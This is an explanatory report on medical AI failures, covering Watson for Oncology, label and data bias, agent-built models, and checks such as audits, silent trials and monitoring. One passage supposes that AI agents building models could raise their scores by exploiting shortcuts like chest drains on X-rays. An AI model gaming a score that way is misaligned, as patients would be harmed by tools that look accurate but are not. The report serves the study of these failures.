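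The hospital's preferences did not suit every country. Specialists at a Copenhagen hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and that hospital decided not to buy it. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. The advice fitted better in Taiwan, where doctors follow the same guidelines as American doctors, although patients there often receive lower doses. IBM replied that hospitals could adapt the system to local practice, drug supplies and costs.

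Agreement with local doctors is a weak test of quality. The 33% rate shows how much the advice depended on where the doctors who trained the system worked, but not whether the Danish or the American doctors were right. The product may have been most useful at a hospital in Mongolia where doctors followed its suggestions almost every time, but the hospital had no cancer specialists, so nobody there was well placed to catch a bad suggestion.

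### Invented patients

STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides that Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy chief health officer for Watson, had presented inside the company a year earlier. The article reports that customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found many unsafe or incorrect recommendations. The slides attributed the errors to the system's training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, or patients they had made up. IBM's executives had told customers that the advice drew on data from real patients.

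In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its packaging carries a prominent warning against giving it to patients who are bleeding badly. The slides include no reports of patients harmed by Watson's advice.

Any cancer specialist would know about that warning, so the size of the training set is a more likely cause than ignorance among the trainers. The set ranged from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM chose these numbers without advice from statisticians. If a patient were described by only ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the cancer has spread or whether there is bleeding, those facts could combine in 1,024 ways. Even 635 different cases would leave more than a third of the combinations without an example. Doctors inventing typical patients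 would probably also leave out difficult cases.

Much of the criticism concerned the use of invented patients, but using real ones would have solved only part of the problem. Records from Memorial Sloan Kettering would have contained more unusual combinations, including patients with bleeding, but they would still have reflected how that hospital's doctors treat patients. To avoid copying one hospital's habits, IBM would have needed data from many hospitals on how well patients did after each treatment.

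Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding case came from IBM's testing of the system and was never advice about a real patient, and that the tool was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) also reports why the hospital used invented cases. The hospital said training had begun with real cases, but standards of care change so fast that old records don't always reflect them, and invented cases could cover more treatment options.

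According to Fortune (2018), IBM called the account "not an accurate or timely representation" and said it had released 11 updates in the previous year, some of which added national guidelines. *The Wall Street Journal* had also reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back Watson cancer projects, according to Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. IBM senior vice president John Kelly wrote in response in August 2018 that research had repeatedly shown the company's cancer tools helping doctors make better decisions, and that the tools had reached 84,000 patients. The two examples in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018) concern a different product, Watson for Genomics.

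### Bad data, haste and missing local tests

People who doubt that developers' lack of medical knowledge is the main cause offer three other explanations. Each can be applied to Watson and the other cases.

Many engineers think the data were never good enough, which would mean that even a team of excellent doctors would have failed. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, list scarce data among the severe obstacles in the field, along with differences between the patients in the training data and those in the clinic. They recommend large, representative datasets, and treat the careful use of domain knowledge as one remedy among several. Lynda Chin led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which the center shelved after spending more than $60 million. She told STAT that even 10,000 lung cancer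 patients are not very many for finding which small groups respond to which treatment.

A lack of data explains errors involving rare diseases and neglected groups of patients well, but not errors caused by wrong labels, which more data can't correct. It also doesn't explain why the data were lacking. Teams collect what somebody thinks is worth collecting, and that judgement takes knowledge and money.

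A second group blames incentives. "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work," the title of a paper by Sambasivan and colleagues, quotes an interviewee who worked on health in India. Interviewees said that new models bring publications and jobs while careful data work brings neither, and that clients want a quick demonstration. Sokol and colleagues similarly argue that research teams choose tasks such as predicting deaths in intensive care mainly because the data are available and the results are easy to score, not because a doctor needs the answer.

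Norden's slides contain frank evidence of commercial pressure. IBM had promoted Watson with studies of how often it agreed with doctors, and in one presentation Norden said the design of these studies made unfavourable results unlikely. He warned that a rigorous study, when IBM was already selling the product, "could be embarrassing at best". Norden was a cancer doctor and understood what was missing, but his knowledge did not help because acting on it would have been expensive.

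The third explanation is that every tool has faults, and the real failure is not checking for them where the tool will be used. Advisory Board's consultants advised hospitals to ask for proof that a tool worked on their own data before committing to it. Norden had earlier rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, saying that nobody runs randomised trials of parachutes either. The comparison is poor because anyone can see whether a parachute has opened, but a patient's poor response to one drug doesn't show how another would have worked.

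Gaps in medical knowledge and poor data can explain how a fault got into a tool. A missing local test can explain only why the fault reached patients. Haste can lead to both the fault and the missing test, because a team in a hurry doesn't find out what it doesn't know or check the tool afterwards. So two explanations can be true of the same case.

### Five earlier cases

Five of the cases told earlier can be sorted by asking what a well-informed person could have changed.

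| Case | What medical knowledge could have changed | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Program that ranked patients by cost | Perhaps the label, but the maker wanted to predict spending and had the records for it | Incentives and convenient data |
| Asthma and pneumonia | The decision to test the model on patients, which doctors' advice did help to stop | Medical knowledge |
| First Epic sepsis model | The use of antibiotic orders as an input | Medical knowledge, then too little independent testing |
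| Chest drains on X-rays | The choice of images, since a radiologist noticed the drains by looking | Medical knowledge |
| Eye screening in Thailand | Very little, because the trouble was dim rooms and slow connections | Too little local testing |

The first row is the most debatable. An expert on access to health care could have warned against using cost as the label, and the maker later worked on a better label, which suggests it had not known of the problem. But competitors also predicted cost, so a lone expert on the team would have been arguing against what customers were buying.

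The sepsis row rests on inference, because the published studies don't show whom Epic consulted or whether anybody objected.

The asthma case is the strongest support for the claim, but it also shows that a doctor on the team helps only if they have something to inspect. The project's doctors could question the asthma rule because they could read it, and a radiologist found the chest drains by looking at images.

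These five cases don't show how common each cause is. They are famous partly because they make good stories, and a gap in medical knowledge makes a better story than a shortage of data.

### AI agents as developers

The developer of a medical model may now be an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code by itself. Such agents can build prediction models from a written description and a folder of data. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025) tested three agents on 20 tasks from past medical-imaging competitions, such as outlining the damage from a stroke on an MRI scan. Each agent had 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and no human help. In the main test, all three ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.

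The researchers ranked each agent against the ten best human entries in each competition, or fewer where ten were not available. A score of 0% meant doing worse than all of them, and 100% meant matching the winner. The agents averaged 5%, 9% and 12%. On the stroke task, the best agent scored 0.04 for overlap with the experts' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human competitors scored 0.79. When sharpening ultrasound images, the agents seem to have treated the task as a change of visual style and ignored the speckle that ultrasound produces.

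Such failures look like a lack of medical knowledge, which Kenia and colleagues count among the causes. They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing this explanation. On ten competitions from an older benchmark, they gave three agents the winning teams' written reports, which explained their methods, for a total of 30 comparisons.

| Result after reading the winner's report | Comparisons |
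|---|---|
| Better | 9 |
| Worse | 16 |
| No change | 5 |

If the agents had lacked only the right idea, the reports should have helped. Kenia and colleagues conclude that the limit "goes beyond domain knowledge" and that the agents could not do the engineering, such as handling three-dimensional scans. They also found that the agents typically used only 10% to 20% of the processor's memory. The reports may instead have included the winners' know-what but left out their know-how, as the labels did in the radiology department. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and because each agent was run only once, the results may partly reflect luck.

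The scores date from late 2025, and the companies have since released much stronger models. Within the study, one agent's stroke score rose from 0.00 to 0.65 when it ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-5, although that still placed it behind most of the ten best entries.

An agent could score better in a competition without noticing what a radiologist would notice. The agents try to raise their score, and a model that finds collapsed lungs by their chest drains would move up the ranking. To reject that shortcut, an agent would have to know that a drain means the patient is already being treated, and have a reason to accept a lower score.

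## Which checks catch these failures before patients are affected?

A team that builds or buys a medical tool can check for faults at every stage, from choosing the label to monitoring the tool in daily use. Each check catches only some kinds of fault, and the evidence for them varies. In the best case, researchers in Toronto found and repaired a useless model before any doctor saw its output. Some other checks have found faults only in old datasets, and a few are proposals that nobody has tested in a working hospital. The studies that introduced these checks did not measure whether they reduced harm to patients.

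### Questioning the label

The easiest check comes before training, when the team asks people who know the disease and the hospital whether the label measures what matters. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 questions for this discussion, covering a model's design, data, validation and use. The first is whether the label is an appropriate proxy for patients' health needs or outcomes. Others are whether staff measure the inputs the same way for everyone and whether one group's records have more gaps.

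The team tried the checklist on four widely used models that predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. It judged the label questionable in all four because readmissions, like costs, measure how much care people use rather than how much they need. Researchers had tested the models in various hospitals and several countries, but none of those studies compared Black patients with White patients.

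Whether readmission is a reasonable label depends on the model's purpose, and it still is for a hospital that only wants to know which patients will come back. The checklist can identify possible problems but doesn't measure them, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether any of the four models underestimated anyone's needs. Retraining the cost program's model on illness showed how much difference a better label can make, but a team will look for a better label only if someone doubts the first one.

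### Recording a dataset's known faults

Developers who download a public dataset usually haven't seen the wards it came from. In *The Data Artifacts Glossary*, Gameiro, Woite and colleagues (2025) propose a public list of each dataset's known biases, hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can suggest an entry, and the project's maintainers review it. The glossary is meant to grow as researchers find new faults, whereas older documentation, such as datasheets, mostly describes how a dataset was collected.

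The first version covers MIMIC-IV, a set of records from more than 70,000 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. One entry reports that pulse oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black and Hispanic patients. Another reports that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than equally ill White patients to be put on a ventilator. A developer planning to use "went on a ventilator" as a label for severe illness would learn from that entry that the label partly reflects doctors' decisions.

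The glossary lists only faults that somebody has already found, and its first entries came from published studies. It will have no entries on a private hospital's data unless the hospital contributes them. The pilot tested the glossary's structure, but nobody has yet tested whether developers who consult it build better models.

### AEquity

A statistical method called AEquity can sometimes flag a bad label or an unbalanced dataset from a small sample (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*). It uses a network that compresses each patient's record and then tries to rebuild the original. AEquity estimates how many examples the network needs to do this well for each group, and more varied groups need more examples. If a label marks some Black and some White patients as high-risk, and the network needs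 many more examples for one set than for the other, the label may be picking out different kinds of people in each group.

Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to the care-management data from the cost program, using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. When total cost defined high risk, the two groups differed by 0.47 on AEquity's logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 40% more examples than the other. When the number of active chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). A developer who saw these results could have questioned the cost label before building anything.

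But AEquity can only compare the labels it is given, and in this case Obermeyer's team had already thought of the better one. AEquity could also miss a label that is equally wrong for every group. The emphysema label in ChestXray14, for example, mostly marked air under the skin, but it could pass the test if it was just as wrong for Black patients as for White ones.

Developers can also use AEquity to decide whether to collect more data from one group or from all of them. On chest X-rays, doing so narrowed the AUC gap between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The improvement looks smaller in the AUCs themselves than in these percentages.

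| Finding | AUC, White patients | AUC, Black patients | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial lung collapse | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 91% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 to 0.76 | 0.75 to 0.76 | 97% |
| Consolidation | 0.67 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.61 | 29% |

Only the first row shows a clear success. The gap for enlarged hearts was already tiny, and for consolidation the model got worse for everyone. In a larger network, the AUC for pneumonia in Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784, but for pneumothorax it fell from 0.744 to 0.737, well within the margin of error.

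Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity can't identify the cause of a difference unless the data contain it. If Black patients' disease looks more varied because they reached hospital later, somebody has to suspect the delay and find evidence of it. Gulamali and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets, not on a tool in use.

### Searching the data for shortcuts

In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reported on software from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that looks for features a model could exploit. One example is a set of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic, in which the camera and the rulers can each reveal which patients came from the cancer clinic.

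*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, software that measures two things for each recorded attribute of an image or patient. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Detectability is how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the image alone. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high, because a model can't use information it can't detect in the image.

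The researchers tried it on a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with the label reduced to malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The software could still recover the year and dimensions after the researchers had shrunk every image to the same size.

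To test how much a utility of about 0.05 could harm a model's performance, the researchers added an artificial mark to images, varied how closely it matched the diagnosis, and trained a model on the marked images. They then tested the model on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark had the same utility as the year and the dimensions, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and the pattern would rarely reverse completely in a real clinic.

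G-AUDIT checks only the attributes that somebody has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest drains automatically, but ChestXray14 had no record of which patients had one until a radiologist marked them by hand. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour doesn't help predict the diagnosis in this collection. A model trained on too few images of dark skin could still do badly on them.

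The software can't distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of disease, since both predict the label and appear in the image. Drenkow and colleagues say that a domain expert has to make that judgement. They identified risks in three datasets but did not test whether removing them led to a better tool.

### Readable models and explanations

Developers have another chance to notice faults if they choose a model whose workings people can inspect, as the doctors did with asthma and pneumonia. Wang and colleagues cite a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but all are more common in the records of people who see doctors often. Anyone who can see the list of predictors can question why they are included.

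Reading a model shows how it predicts the label but can't show whether the label was the right one. All four readmission models are logistic regressions with visible weights, and their label is still doubtful. Readable models aren't necessarily fairer either. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) compared two models on simulated data with a built-in gender bias. On a measure where 0 means equal treatment, the logistic regression scored 0.256, which was statistically significant, and the less readable random forest scored 0.055, which was not. One simulation can't show which kind of model is usually fairer.

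Image models have no list of weights that a doctor could check, so developers often supply heat maps of the areas that influenced each result. Heat maps can help reviewers ask useful questions about errors, but they are weak protection on their own, and clinicians who saw such explanations still followed biased advice.

### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives developers and hospitals a procedure for systematically examining a model once it has been built. The procedure is adapted from a general method for auditing AI, and the running example is a tool that looks for hip fractures on X-rays.

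1. Scoping: the auditors write down what the tool is for and what it should improve. The hip tool should get patients with a fracture admitted and operated on sooner.
2. Mapping: they list what could go wrong between taking the X-ray and treating the patient, then rank the risks. The hip audit scored severity from 1 to 4, where 4 could mean injury or death, and frequency from 1 to 4, where 4 meant several times a day. The scores decide what to investigate first and do not measure safety.
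3. Collecting material: they gather test data, earlier evaluations and descriptions of the training data. They rarely need the tool's code, because they can learn most of what they need by submitting new cases.
4. Testing: they read through the errors, compare subgroups, and alter inputs on purpose, as DeGrave's team did when it swapped the markers on X-rays.
5. Reflection: they decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model or move its threshold. A hospital can add a human check, exclude some patients or stop using the tool.

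The hip tool was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. The auditor reviewed its mistakes and saw many abnormal bones and joints, including some affected by Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The auditor then labelled every such hip in the dataset and found that the tool was wrong on 50% of them. Comparing error rates by sex or age might never have revealed this weakness. If 20 of 1,000 hips were abnormal, for example, they would account for only ten of the tool's 25 errors.

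One remedy is not to use the tool on patients with deformed hips, but Liu and colleagues warn that such exclusions can create a two-tier system if the excluded patients then receive worse care.

The hip audit shows that the procedure can find a serious fault hidden by the average, but not that patients did better afterwards. The full procedure is still a proposal. Liu and colleagues also do not say who should carry out the audits, since few people have both the clinical and the computing skills.

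### Subgroup tests and external validation

Liu and colleagues recommend testing a model separately on the groups in a study's table of patient characteristics, such as age and sex, and then on groups that clinicians consider risky, such as X-rays with a chest drain. Auditors should also test any group that turns up among the model's errors. These tests catch faults that don't show in an overall figure. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), for example, cites a meta-analysis in which the AUC of skin models was 0.07 lower for darker skin than for lighter skin.

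Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a tool works equally well for 20 groups and the auditors test each at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ, assuming the tests are independent. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a subgroup result as a lead to confirm in a larger sample. Subgroup tests depend on the labels, so they can miss patients whose illness doctors never recorded.

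External validation catches models that depend on one hospital's practices. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for an eye-screening system that its developers tested on ten outside datasets. Its sensitivity was at least 92% on all ten, but its specificity ranged from 73% to 92%. At those rates, every 100 eyes that needed no referral would produce 27 false alarms at one clinic and eight at another. Wang and colleagues cite a kidney-injury model that performed excellently at its home hospital and worse at all five others.

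Testing a model at other hospitals doesn't reveal a misleading pattern that is common to all of them, such as the link between asthma and a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Devices without reported validation have been recalled more often, though the lack of validation may not be the cause.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool runs on current patients in the hospital that plans to use it, but the clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto. The model read ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor drainage, and predicted which infants would need surgery. In the first trial, from August to December 2020, it flagged every kidney.

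| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images kept out of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same trial, after adding age and side of the body to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| The same trial, after also changing the image format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The team first suspected the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had an obstructed right kidney. Adjusting for both made almost no difference. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model raised the AUC to 0.85. No doctor would have predicted this fault from knowing about kidneys, and the model's first test could not have revealed it because all the test images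 came from the original collection.

The second trial's result is more convincing because it used new patients who had played no part in the repair. The team also found a sensitivity of at least 95% in every subgroup it could assess, but the 100% figure for girls is based on only six obstructed kidneys. The paper reports specificity above 50% in all groups, although its table gives 48% for left-sided cases.

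This is the clearest evidence that a check prevented errors, since the original model would have returned a warning for every infant. A silent trial can't correct a flawed label, though. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so predicting an unnecessary operation would be scored as correct. Because nobody acts on the output, the trial also can't show whether clinicians would ignore good advice, follow bad advice or help patients by using the tool. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials to test how a model performs in conditions that differ from its training data, and prospective studies, especially randomised trials, to measure its effect on patients.

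Some hospitals have adopted silent trials. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS tool that first ran in "shadow mode", with the results used to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents. But *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that these trials have received less attention than building models or formally testing them in the clinic. Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the Toronto study, leads an international project that is drafting guidance. She wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

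### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring a tool in use can catch what earlier tests can't, such as a change in the patients, scanners or software. Little has been published on how well it works. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after development. Only some of these followed tools in live use, mostly in radiology and in rich countries. The search left out hospitals' internal reports, so hospitals may do more monitoring than these studies show.

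Monitoring is difficult because hospitals often don't know whether a tool's prediction was correct. Liu and colleagues point out that staff don't routinely record a confirmed diagnosis for every patient the tool assesses, so monitors may have to rely on complaints and reports of harm. Those sources miss most biased predictions. Monitoring only for change will also miss a fault that was present from the first day, because it is part of the baseline.

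El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when it was tied to a procedure for correcting problems. One such arrangement, already common for other medical devices, is a hard stop. The hospital and the developer agree on a minimum performance level before launch, and staff withdraw the tool at once if it falls below that level. Liu and colleagues recommend hard stops for AI but give no evidence of their effect on patients.

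### Reviewing individual failures

Surgeons hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review a bad outcome in detail, without blaming anyone, to prevent the next one. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI. After someone reported an error or near miss, staff would fill in a standard form and save the tool's input, output and version before these were lost. A group of clinicians and technical staff would then work out what happened, and a named person would have to carry out the remedy.

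One of the paper's five cases concerns methotrexate, a drug that people with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. Taking the weekly dose every day can be fatal. A new patient asks her doctor for a refill of 10 mg a day, as printed on her pill bottle. Her previous clinic's records give the dose but not how often to take it. The doctor consults Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which recommends 10 mg daily and routine monitoring. The review sorts the case under four headings.

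| Heading | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Incomplete records and a wrong instruction on the bottle |
| Mechanism | The model accepted the bottle's instruction and missed a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | A dangerous prescription, if the doctor accepts the advice |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on how often methotrexate is taken, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills |

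Separating the headings helps the group choose a remedy. The model's instructions already required it to name any missing information that affected a recommendation, so another instruction might not have helped. A fixed rule in the prescribing software would block a daily dose whatever the model wrote.

The researchers made the five illustrative cases by giving written scenarios to language models, so no patients were involved. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both co-wrote the paper, so outsiders might agree less often. Mui and colleagues state that nobody has yet tested the process prospectively.

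A review also starts only when somebody notices a problem and suspects the AI. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose of methotrexate, but review meetings, like reports to the FDA, will rarely uncover bias against a group of patients.
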